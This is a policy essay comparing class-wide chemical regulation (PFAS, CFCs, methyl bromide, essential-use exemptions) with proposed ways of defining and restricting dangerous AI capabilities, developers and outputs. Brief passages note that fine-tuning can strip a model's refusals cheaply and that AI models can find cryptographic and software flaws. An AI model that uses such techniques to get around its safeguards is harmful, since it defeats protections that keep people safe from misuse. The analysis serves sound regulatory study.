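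The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is moving to new cryptographic standards, and it is better to find a flaw in a candidate like HAWK before everyone adopts it. He made an exception for the possibility that AI breaks all the hard problems cryptography depends on. The joint statement makes a similar case for the companies' own tests, because cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them.

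This is true of hacking more generally. In August 2026 AI and technology companies signed a letter predicting more, and more complicated, AI-driven attacks as developers keep building models that are good at both attack and defence (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nobody knows how to make a model that can find flaws for defenders but not for attackers, whereas chemists could remove the chlorine from a refrigerant and still have a good refrigerant. The companies are restricting what the models will do and for whom, rather than proposing to remove the ability to attack. OpenAI, for example, announced that only trusted testers would at first get the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

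#### Where the ability begins

Capabilities also lack a defining feature as clear as a carbon-fluorine bond. The pledge covers "new attacks on widely used cryptography", but the July results show how ambiguous that wording is. HAWK was only a candidate, so it was not widely used. AES is widely used, but the attack worked on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Read literally, the pledge might cover neither result, although cryptographers often begin work on a full cipher by attacking a simplified one. A company can use common sense to interpret its own rule, but a court deciding whether to fine the company needs a clearer definition.

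Someone also has to test models to find out which ones belong to the class. Some results are easy to check. Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checked proof helps there, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Showing that a model can't find any attacks is much harder than checking the ones it has already found.

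A class defined by ability therefore has the same drawback as Britain's definition of psychoactive substances by their effect, because testers still have to examine each new model or substance. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law applies only to models with a known dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for that property or disclose it. Chemical companies had the same incentive, and the EPA fined DuPont for withholding information about PFOA.

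A law could reverse the incentive by presuming that a model has the ability until its developer shows otherwise. ECHA's risk committee took this approach to PFAS that might break down completely. For AI, the law would have to limit which models the presumption covers, or even the developer of a spreadsheet assistant would have to show that it can't break ciphers. The obvious limit is some measure of size or general performance, so the ability class would again depend on a proxy.

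### A forbidden output

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices regardless of which model is used. Article 5 forbids, for example, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and some kinds of social scoring. In 2026 the EU added a ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, which took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a more lenient rule for small companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

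The final wording is in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's free and explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to handle it, for instance in a criminal investigation.

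A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it by offering a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct observed or reported misuse. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material, so generating it by accident is not a violation.

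The law's preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. An image model that could make a sexual deepfake is lawful if its provider filters the training data, trains the model to refuse, checks its outputs, or otherwise keeps the risk low enough by the standards of the day. This is closer to an emission limit than to a full ban, because the EU allows a model to have the capability as long as it produces very few such deepfakes.

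The EU's ban on "nudifying" apps depends on what the app produces, so a seller cannot avoid it by changing the underlying model. An app that used a smaller, distilled or untested model would be just as illegal. The EU has thus regulated one kind of AI output as a class, which it is still trying to do for PFAS.

The ban also came quickly. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not contain it (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Council of member states added it in March 2026, at about the same time as Parliament, and it applied less than nine months later. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the package through Parliament, was the ban's leading sponsor (Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's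 *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), though the vote also covered postponed deadlines and many other changes.

In comments that the Council of the EU collected from governments, Ireland supported the ban, while Finland warned that new prohibitions would delay the package and make the law less predictable. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but calls the bans rushed. It says the AI Act already had a proper procedure for reviewing the list of banned practices. It also objects that companies in the EU can still export AI systems that they may not sell at home.

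#### Lawful work and speech

Sexual deepfakes are a favourable case for a class-wide rule because hardly any lawful customers need them, and the lawful uses are few enough for the preamble to describe. The ban doesn't cover medical simulations or virtual try-on apps if the person consents or if nothing intimate shows. Doctors may also use such images to treat a patient who can't consent. The ban also excludes cartoonish pictures, nudes that don't depict a particular person, and edits that don't make an existing image more revealing.

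The EU needed these limits because the ban restricts expression, as the preamble acknowledges. The preamble argues that the restriction is proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers of ordinary systems. That argument is fairly convincing for users, who know whether they are trying to make a deepfake, but less so for providers. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" is vague, the fines are large, and the cheapest way to avoid them is to refuse all nudity, including the art and medical illustration that the law permits. The ban had applied for three days by 5 December, so nobody knows yet how many providers will do this.

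A ban on outputs gets much harder to write when the lawful uses are common. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill about AI in important decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments, but it defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed both before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The problem is worse for cyberattacks. A working attack on a piece of software looks the same whether a criminal or the engineer who has to fix the flaw asked for it, so the output alone can't define the offence.

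### A kind of development

#### Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and Prince Harry called for a ban on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). Their one-sentence text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, would keep the ban in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The statement's website shows 71,390 signatures.

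Several signatories explained their reasons in a press release from the institute, the campaign group that organised the call (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to first work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the call as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", not a ban in the usual sense. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development.

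This is a strict form of the "no data, no market" rule for chemicals, with the burden of proof on the developer and the ban starting before anyone makes the product. The signatories also answer the objection that the hazard is what customers pay for. They believe that controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education can provide most of the benefits. If they are right, the banned class excludes nearly everything people need, but if the most valuable uses require a system that is good at everything, the ban would sacrifice far more benefits than they expect.

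The call's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. The statement describes it as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at two thirds of such tasks would meet only the second description. More seriously, a ban on development has to apply before the system exists, and nobody can predict which training run will produce one. Regulators would need a sign they could check in advance, and the call doesn't propose one. Without it, cautious researchers might abandon harmless work, and bolder companies might insist that their next model would fall just short of superintelligence.

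This criticism is a little unfair to a one-sentence statement whose stated aim is to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A legislature could fill in the details. But premise 4 is about those details, and the signatories agreed on the goal without having to agree on a definition.

#### Models trained on biological data

The 2023 order defined one class by how its models are developed. Its ordinary reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins) it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. This definition is more practical than "superintelligence" because a developer knows before training starts what data it will use and can estimate the compute.

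The threshold soon proved a poor fit. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models shortly after the order. One of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had used about 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the threshold, and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. Compute for such models had been growing eight to ten times a year. At that rate, many of their successors would have crossed the threshold within about a year.

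The word "primarily" left a gap in the other direction. Galactica, a language model from Meta, had used more than 10²³ operations and some biological data, but its training material was mostly text, so it probably escaped. Epoch AI imagined a much larger model, trained with 10²⁵ operations on about 10 trillion tokens. If protein sequences average 200 amino acids, and each amino acid counts as one token, then all 7 billion or so known sequences come to:

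7 × 10⁹ × 200 = 1.4 × 10¹² tokens

That is 14% of the training data. The model could learn from every protein sequence in the public databases and still not be "primarily" biological. It would also be below the general threshold, so its developer would not have to report it, although it might match or exceed smaller models that the order covered.

A class defined by data also groups together models with very different purposes. A large share of the models in a later survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, design proteins, drugs or genetic sequences. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, and Epoch AI singles out this group as a particular concern for biosecurity. A rule about predicting these properties would be narrower than a rule about the data, but it would again require defining and testing an ability, which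 is difficult.

The order only required reports, so a medical company covered by mistake would have faced some paperwork but no ban. The current American approach is looser. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers choose whether to have government agencies review "covered frontier models" for 30 days before release (mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*).

### The developer

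Ball and Ramakrishnan would define the class by company. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration. In 2025 they counted five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

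They think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. American law regulates drugs product by product, which suits an industry where development is slow and a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Similarly, an AI model that was safe last week may become unsafe because someone has found a way around its refusals or the company has connected it to something new.

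Their proposal avoids having to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, which is a problem for both the EU and California. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in all the models it trains, stores or offers. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it calls the result a new model, an update or a new set of tools. It couldn't avoid disclosure by relabelling a model, as OpenAI could when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

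A rule that applies to the company can also cover hazards that don't belong to any one model. Thieves might steal the method for training a powerful system, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the company's safety checks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models, a skilful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its tests even if the two were dangerous together.

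One objection to a spending limit is that companies will split up to stay below it, much as companies in other fields bunch just below size thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already treat related companies as one, for example in bankruptcy and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. A company that spends many times the limit would also have to split into many pieces.

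Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous abilities outside the big companies are a more serious problem for the proposal. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a rule about a few large developers would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the rule would remain necessary, because the largest companies would still produce the newest risks, but they say they have no very good answer for everyone else. They mention strict limits on possessing powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and whether such limits would work without international agreement.

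### Five cases compared

The table applies each definition to the five cases. "Development" has two columns because its two examples give different results. For the ability class, the table shows how a law with this definition would apply, since the companies' own pledge binds only them.

| Case | Dangerous ability | EU deepfake ban | Superintelligence | Biological data above 10²³ | Large developer |
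|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled copy | Yes, if a test finds the ability | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | No | Usually no | Only if a covered company makes it |
| Small fine-tune | Yes | Yes for whoever offers it, unclear for the original provider | No | Unclear | Only if a covered company makes or hosts it |
| Weaker model with strong tools | Only if testers use similar tools | Yes | Probably no | No | Only if a covered company runs it |
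| Foreign open-weight model | Yes, but hard to enforce | Probably, but hard to enforce | No | Yes on paper, if it meets both conditions | Only if the company is large and within reach |
| Narrow medical model | Usually no | No | No | Yes, if it is large enough | Usually no |

The EU's ban does best. It covers the distilled copy if the copy produces the forbidden output, even if another company made it with a fraction of the original's training compute. The biological threshold does worst because it misses the distilled copy, which needs less compute, and catches the medical model if that model is large enough. The superintelligence column is nearly all "no" because the call is about future systems, so leaving out present ones is not a flaw. But the call would do nothing about a present-day model that can already help with an attack.

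Fine-tuning exposes a gap in the EU's wording. A provider isn't responsible for an output that takes "significant technical modification" to produce, but the law doesn't define the phrase. Removing a model's refusals may take ten examples and less than a dollar. If "significant" refers to effort, the provider should have prepared for such an easy change, but if it refers to effect, the change is large enough that the provider isn't responsible. Anyone who sells the altered model for making deepfakes, or uses it to make them, breaks the ban under either interpretation.

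Any definition based on the model alone has difficulty accounting for tools. The AI Act's bans apply to AI systems, which include the software around a model, so a weak model in a well-designed deepfake app is still covered. Whether a model falls into an ability class depends on how testers set up the test. If they give it a bare prompt and attackers later give it specialist software, the model may have the abilities that define the class without being officially classified in it. A large enough team of agents might even count as superintelligent when no single agent did, and the call doesn't specify whether it covers models or whole systems.

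The developer class does poorly in the table because it covers a short list of companies, and in most of these cases somebody else makes the model. But the companies on that list usually have the strongest models first. If a rule made them search for new dangers, legislators could learn which abilities or outputs to name next, much as the two companies' tests gave warning about cryptography. The developer and output classes therefore work better together than alone. An ability class can cover some of the cases they miss if it restricts who may use the ability and for what, rather than banning it.

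#### Weights that nobody can recall

None of the four classes deals well with foreign open-weight models. Researchers at Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotech company made xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was six times over the American threshold, but an American order had little power over a university in Beijing. Most of the biological models Epoch AI examined were free to download. The 2023 order called for a public consultation on models with widely available weights, and cited both their benefits to innovation and the risk that people would remove their safeguards.

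The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer a system in the EU, and its bans cover open-source systems too. Under the 2026 amendment, when people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released. That can mean blocking the user and fixing the filter on a website, but little more than releasing a safer version and asking people to switch when the weights have been published. It is also unclear how the ban applies to a file of weights alone, because the Act treats a model as part of an AI system, not as a system in itself.

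Published weights are like a chemical that never breaks down, because copies stay on other people's computers even if the developer withdraws the model. A class rule can prevent further releases but can't recall weights that are already public. This is an argument for applying rules before release, and the best one for presuming that an untested model belongs to the class.

Unlike a persistent chemical, an old model can become less dangerous without changing, because people can change what it might attack. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to cryptography based on different mathematics, which doesn't share the weaknesses they found. They had planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, a downloaded model that can exploit those weaknesses will be able to use them only against old messages that someone has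 stored. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly recommend heavy spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient. Replacing a vulnerable target works only where a replacement exists, and there is none for the human immune system.

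## Essential-use exemptions in chemical law

A ban on all PFAS would cover both surgical gowns and ski wax. According to premise 5 of the case for class rules, exemptions can allow the gowns while the wax stays banned. Chemical law has been trying to make this kind of distinction since the 1970s, under the name "essential use".

A use of a chemical is essential if it is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and no acceptable alternative exists. The term describes the use, not the chemical itself. Cousins, De Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Finding essentiality feasible*, insist on this distinction because few functions depend on one particular chemical. Calling a chemical essential also protects its sellers from competitors with better alternatives.

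A use can be socially useful or profitable without being essential. Some people value cosmetics for their effect on self-esteem, but society would function without PFAS in them. Garnett and Van Calster (2021), in *The Concept of Essential Use*, point out that an essential use "is not necessarily the same as an economic use". One procedure under REACH is more permissive, letting a company keep using a dangerous substance if the social and economic benefits, which can include jobs and trade, outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

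American states prefer the term "currently unavoidable use". In Maine, a use of PFAS qualifies if the PFAS are critical to a product that is essential for health, safety or the functioning of society, and alternatives are not reasonably available (Maine DEP, 2025). This is nearly the same test as essential use, but the name is misleading if taken literally. If PFAS made the fastest ski wax, they would be unavoidable for skiers who wanted that speed, but the use still wouldn't be essential.

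### From spray cans to PFAS

Garnett and Van Calster trace the idea of essential use to 1978, when the Carter administration banned "non-essential" aerosol sprays to cut emissions of the CFCs they used as propellants. The ban affected nearly $3 billion of sales. Canada and several Nordic countries took similar action. American regulators then moved towards setting limits based on measured doses, especially after a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on benzene, and the idea fell out of favour.

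At the 1992 Copenhagen meeting on the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, several delegates argued that air conditioning might be essential in one place and a luxury in another, and that people would have to give up luxuries that damaged the environment. The treaty's members then adopted Decision IV/25. It counts a use of an ozone-depleting substance as essential only if the use is needed for health or safety, or is "critical for the functioning of society", including its cultural and intellectual life. The use must also have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, members may allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and existing stocks and recycled material can't meet the need.

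The Stockholm Convention has no essential-use test, so a government can register an exemption for a listed chemical without justifying it. A "specific exemption" expires after five years unless the government makes a case for extending it, and Cousins and colleagues found that by 2021 no country had applied for an extension. An "acceptable purpose", the treaty's other kind of exemption, has no time limit.

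A panel of academics proposed applying essential use to PFAS in 2015, and Cousins and co-authors worked out the details in 2019. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had already agreed that the chemicals were dangerous, and used the test to grant exceptions. Cousins and co-authors would instead use it to decide which uses of a whole group to phase out, without first assessing each chemical's risk. They intend it for classes like PFAS, in which most members have had no detailed toxicity testing. They say it isn't needed for a chemical with a known unacceptable risk, since governments should already be phasing that out.

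In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission promised to end all uses of PFAS that were not "proven essential to society", according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026). In April 2024 the Commission published criteria for essential uses of the most harmful chemicals in general. They follow the two parts of the Montreal test and give examples of what society needs, including treatment of serious illness, energy supply, scientific research and the protection of cultural heritage. An alternative must be safer and perform well enough for society's purposes, but it doesn't have to perform as well as the original. The criteria are guidance and have legal force only where a law adopts them. The Commission has since suspended the revision of REACH, which was the obvious opportunity to adopt them.

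### The two parts of the test and their order

Cousins and colleagues first identify what the chemical does in a particular product. They then consider whether health, safety or society depends on that function, and look for alternatives only if it does.

| Is the function necessary? | Is there a suitable alternative? | Category | Example for PFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Irrelevant | Non-essential | Ski wax |
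| Yes | Yes | Substitutable | Firefighting foam at commercial airports |
| Yes | No | Essential for now | Surgical gowns that repel many kinds of liquid |

Assessing alternatives is slow and expensive, so regulators save a lot of work by first asking whether a use is necessary. Ski wax fails that test, so they never have to assess its alternatives. If they assessed alternatives first, they might find that no other wax was as fast and be tempted to exempt the original.

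The search for alternatives also includes different materials and changes in how people work that might remove the need for the chemical. Complicated products have to be assessed part by part. A mobile phone may contain PFAS in its battery, circuit boards, chips, wiring and the fingerprint-resistant coating on its screen, and someone who thinks phones are essential can still reject the coating.

### CFCs in asthma inhalers

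Developed countries had to stop producing CFCs for most purposes at the start of 1996, but asthma inhalers still used them to propel the drug into the lungs. Each year, governments that wanted an exemption requested an amount, a technical panel reviewed the request, and the members of the Montreal Protocol approved a figure.

The need was hard to dispute, so the arguments were mostly about alternatives. The first American inhaler with an HFC propellant won approval in 1996, but doctors needed replacements for several drugs and enough of each. The members narrowed the exemption as replacements appeared. In 2000 they decided that new CFC inhalers for asthma and similar diseases would generally not count as essential. In 2003 they told developed countries to submit plans for ending CFC inhalers of salbutamol, the most common asthma drug, or lose their exemptions. The United States stopped sales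 of those inhalers at the end of 2008.

The amount approved for the United States fell from 1,902 tonnes in 2005 to 92 in 2010, the last year of its exemption. In 2008, the EPA gave companies only 27 of the 385 tonnes available.

Developing countries had until 2010 to stop. For that year, eight of them requested exemptions for a total of about 2,100 tonnes for inhalers, and the members approved all but about 50 tonnes. China had the last exemption, for 183 tonnes in 2015. The process therefore took almost twenty years to finish.

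When the United States banned CFC inhalers, cheap generic salbutamol inhalers disappeared from pharmacies because the replacements were under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the average amount privately insured patients paid per prescription rose from about $14 to $25 with the ban. The new inhalers may also need an exemption, because HFC-134a, a common replacement propellant, is a PFAS under the EU's definition, and the proposed PFAS exemption for medicines covers only their active ingredients.

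### Methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas, to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol created a separate "critical use" exemption, whose first condition was easier to meet than that of the essential-use exemption. A government had to show only that going without the gas would cause a "significant market disruption", rather than that health, safety or society depended on it. The second condition still required that growers have no feasible alternative.

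The United States received well over half of all the methyl bromide approved for 2005. It had asked for about 10,750 tonnes.

| Year | CFCs for inhalers approved for the US (tonnes) | Methyl bromide for critical uses approved for the US (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,902 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 1,100 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 1,000 | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 385 | 5,356 |
| 2009 | 282 | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 92 | 3,233 |
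| 2011 | None | 2,055 |
| 2012 | None | 1,023 |
| 2013 | None | 562 |
| 2014 | None | 442 |
| 2015 | None | 377 |
| 2016 | None | 235 |

The United States' 2005 exemption for methyl bromide was 37% of what the country had used in 1991, even though the Montreal Protocol's general limit fell from 30% to zero that year. American companies also held stocks larger than the year's exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA over the exemption and lost in 2006. The court held that the treaty members' decisions on critical uses were not enforceable American law.

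Cousins and colleagues write that the treaty "long exempted" methyl bromide because people wrongly considered it indispensable to farming. Europe's experience supports them, since the European Community went from about 4,400 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009, even though Spain and Italy grow plenty of strawberries and tomatoes. American soil and climate are different, so this doesn't prove that every American grower could have switched as fast.

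But the US exemption for methyl bromide lasted 12 years, compared with 15 for inhalers, and it shrank every year. The complaint is more convincing about how much the members allowed at the start than about how long the exemption lasted.

A different methyl bromide exemption has hardly shrunk. The phase-out never applied to fumigating traded goods such as timber and grain to kill pests before shipment or in quarantine. Governments don't have to nominate an amount or show that they have no alternative, and the world still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for these treatments.

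### Maine's eleven petitions

Maine has banned PFAS in a growing list of products since 2023. On 1 January 2026 the ban extended to cookware, cosmetics, cleaning products, dental floss, ski wax and several other categories, and from 2032 it will cover almost all products not already exempt. Manufacturers who wanted an exemption from the 2026 ban had to apply by 1 June 2025.

Maine's Department of Environmental Protection received 11 proposals and recommended two, Bergeson and Hutton reported in July 2025 in *MDEP Receives 11 CUU Proposals for Products Containing Intentionally Added PFAS*. The state's Board of Environmental Protection approved two. Both exemptions are for cleaning products, according to National Law Review, and they end on 1 January 2031, according to Fox Rothschild's *Maine DEP Issues Initial Currently Unavoidable Use Determinations for PFAS Containing Products* (2025). The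 rule took effect on 7 October 2025, about four months after the application deadline.

The procedure discourages delay in several ways. Maine DEP's *PFAS in Products* (2026) explains that a banned product stays off the market while its application is pending, so a manufacturer gains nothing by delaying. For later bans, companies must apply at least 18 months ahead. A company that reapplies after a refusal should provide new evidence, and the second review can take up to 18 months. Successful applicants have to report their products and pay a fee.

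The system is less strict than two approvals out of eleven suggests, because the applications were for the easier cases. The legislature had already exempted medical devices, drugs, semiconductors, motor vehicles, boats, and products that must meet federal aviation or military standards, among others, without requiring their makers to show that they had no alternative. Cooling equipment has until 2040. Many of these exemptions come from a 2024 law called *An Act to Support Manufacturers Whose Products Contain Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*. The 2032 ban will bring harder cases, from makers of industrial products.

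### The exemptions in the EU's PFAS proposal

Most of the exemptions the five countries proposed would last 6.5 or 13.5 years after the restriction enters into force, which is the general 18-month transition plus five or 12 years. ECHA's economic committee accepted the five- and 12-year periods for practical reasons but called the choice rather arbitrary, according to White & Case.

ECHA's risk committee supported sector-specific exemptions only for protective equipment and the agents that keep it waterproof. The economic committee was more generous in its draft opinion of March 2026.

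| Use | Proposed length | Risk committee | Economic committee, March draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 13.5 years | Supports | Justified, partly so for some risk categories |
| Most medical devices, hard chrome plating, several uses in energy, electronics and semiconductors | Mostly 6.5 or 13.5 years | Does not support | Justified or likely justified |
| Radio-frequency equipment | 13.5 years, added by the economic committee | Not among the exemptions it supports | Likely justified |
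| Strings for professional musicians | 13.5 years, added by the economic committee | Not among the exemptions it supports | Could be justified |
| Food packaging, some vehicle air conditioning | Mostly 6.5 or 13.5 years | Does not support | Not enough data to decide |
| Active ingredients of medicines and pesticides | No limit | Accepts in principle | Rejects the lack of a time limit |
| Spare parts | Up to 20 years | Accepts in principle | Too broad as drafted |
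| Eight sectors added after the 2023 consultation, such as military equipment and printing | Varies | Not assessed by sector | Exempt for now, until someone evaluates them |

The risk committee estimated that a full ban would cut PFAS emissions by 96%, or about 3.3 million tonnes, over 30 years. With the five countries' exemptions, the cut would be 76%, and industry would release about 700,000 tonnes more. The exemptions for protective equipment account for only about 5,900 tonnes, so nearly all the extra emissions would come from uses that the committee didn't want to exempt. If the Commission grants those exemptions anyway, the committee wants labels, instructions for safe use and disposal, and a PFAS management plan for each industrial site. ECHA (2026) repeated the call for extra controls in a June summary.

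Despite the EU's promise in 2020, neither committee applied the essential-use test, and both worked under REACH's existing rules. The economic committee objected to basing exemptions solely on a lack of alternatives. It wanted to weigh the emissions against the social and economic effects of a ban. Necessity came up most directly with the musicians' strings. The committee had no data on the costs and said the decision depended on how much policymakers valued culture.

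Campaigners and industry still disagree over PFAS exemptions. In EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), environmental groups ask for few exemptions, with strict time limits. A study for the European Parliament's industry committee found that manufacturers in aerospace, defence, green energy and semiconductors often can't replace the PFAS they use. It recommended exemptions without time limits for critical sectors (CDX, 2026).

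### Objections to the concept

#### Who decides what society needs

Cousins and colleagues discuss a commentary by an industry critic, who argued that essentiality is highly subjective and pointed out that governments closed different businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. They accept that answers will differ between places, but reply that chemical law already allows for such differences. For example, the EU divides its territory into three zones for authorising pesticides because pests and weather differ between Finland and Greece. They also suggest that social scientists could survey the public about which uses matter.

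This reply shows that countries can live with different answers, but it doesn't identify a right one. Garnett and Van Calster, who take no side on whether the concept is a good idea, note that regulators have no index for calculating whether society needs a non-stick pan, so they have to use their judgement. REACH also requires value judgements, but regulators can express more of them as costs and benefits, which makes them easier to defend in court even if the numbers are rough.

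Critics also argued that hospitals would have been less ready for COVID-19 if governments had judged PFAS in protective clothing non-essential before 2020. Cousins and colleagues expect that uses judged non-essential will rarely become essential later, and note that chemical laws often allow emergency approvals. Such approvals only partly solve the problem, because quickly legalizing production doesn't reopen factories that closed years earlier.

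#### The work of assessing uses

Supporters expect the essential-use concept to be faster than assessing thousands of chemicals one by one. But it replaces a long list of chemicals with a long list of uses that regulators have to examine. Maine handled 11 applications in four months. In the EU, the economic committee would exempt the eight unevaluated sectors for now, so the public rather than the manufacturer would bear the burden of a slow assessment.

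Critics add that the concept would stop companies from inventing convenient new products. Cousins and colleagues answer that it redirects invention towards safer ones, and cite a Swedish project in which small companies developed PFAS-free paper, textiles, cosmetics and firefighting foam. They also argue that the concept needn't lead to regrettable substitution, because a non-essential use needs no substitute. This is a good answer for uses such as ski wax, but for substitutable uses they rely on a careful comparison of alternatives, and admit that data on these may be missing.

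#### Lobbying and uses that only look essential

A use of a chemical can seem essential because a rule was written around that chemical. The American military's specification for firefighting foam required it to contain fluorine or to spread in a way that fluorine-free foams couldn't match. Aviation regulators extended the specification to civilian airports. Companies developed fluorine-free foams that put out fuel fires as well as many of the old ones did, but couldn't get them approved until Congress changed the law. An assessor who only checked which foams met the specification would have concluded that there was no alternative.

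Companies can also defend such a standard. A furniture test kept flame retardants in demand, and their makers spent years resisting changes to it.

Cousins and colleagues propose reviewing every essential use every few years, setting an end date for each, and funding research on replacements. A company that knows its exemption will end once somebody finds an alternative has a reason to look for one. But the incumbent may prefer that nobody finds an alternative, so reviewers also need evidence from competitors and independent scientists.

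Regulators can also use the word "essential" without applying any test. In 2003 the EU withdrew approval for the pesticide aldicarb but allowed some countries to continue certain "essential uses" for a limited time. The EU's top court upheld the decision. As far as Garnett and Van Calster know, the manufacturer, Bayer CropScience, never had to produce a report explaining why those uses were essential.

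### Why some exemptions ended and others stayed

A limit on quantity seems to matter more than regular review in ending exemptions. The Montreal Protocol's members reviewed the exemptions for inhalers and methyl bromide in much the same way, so review alone can't explain why some exemptions ended sooner. Both covered a limited tonnage that governments had to request again, and both fell to zero in the United States. Quarantine fumigation, which has no limit and needs no nomination, continues at about the same level.

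The effort of requesting an extension also affects whether exemptions last. Under the Stockholm Convention, a specific exemption lapses unless a government justifies keeping it, and for years none tried. This may be partly because the exempted uses were already dying out.

The wording of the first part of the test affects how much an exemption permits more than how long it lasts. The "market disruption" criterion allowed thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide to be used on crops that nobody would call critical to society. It also gave growers an argument for exemption that remained valid as long as the alternatives cost more.

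The companies that sold CFC inhalers were also developing the replacements and held patents on them, so they stood to gain when the exemption ended. Regulators can't easily create that incentive elsewhere, and strawberry growers, who would only have faced higher costs, didn't have it. The members also barred most new CFC inhalers from the exemption after 2000, which kept the number of companies that depended on it from growing.

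The EU's PFAS proposal meets these standards only in part. Most of its exemptions have end dates, and companies would have to report each year how much they sell. But it would not cap total sales, and the temporary exemption for the eight unevaluated sectors would last until their evaluation is finished.

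## Essential-use exemptions for AI capabilities

The last premise of the case for class rules is that exemptions can preserve the uses society needs. No law yet withholds a general ability such as hacking from everyone except essential users, but AI companies have started voluntarily limiting certain abilities to users they have vetted, a practice known as trusted access.

### How the companies choose users

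On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used the same skill. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

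In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and health care. It chose organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

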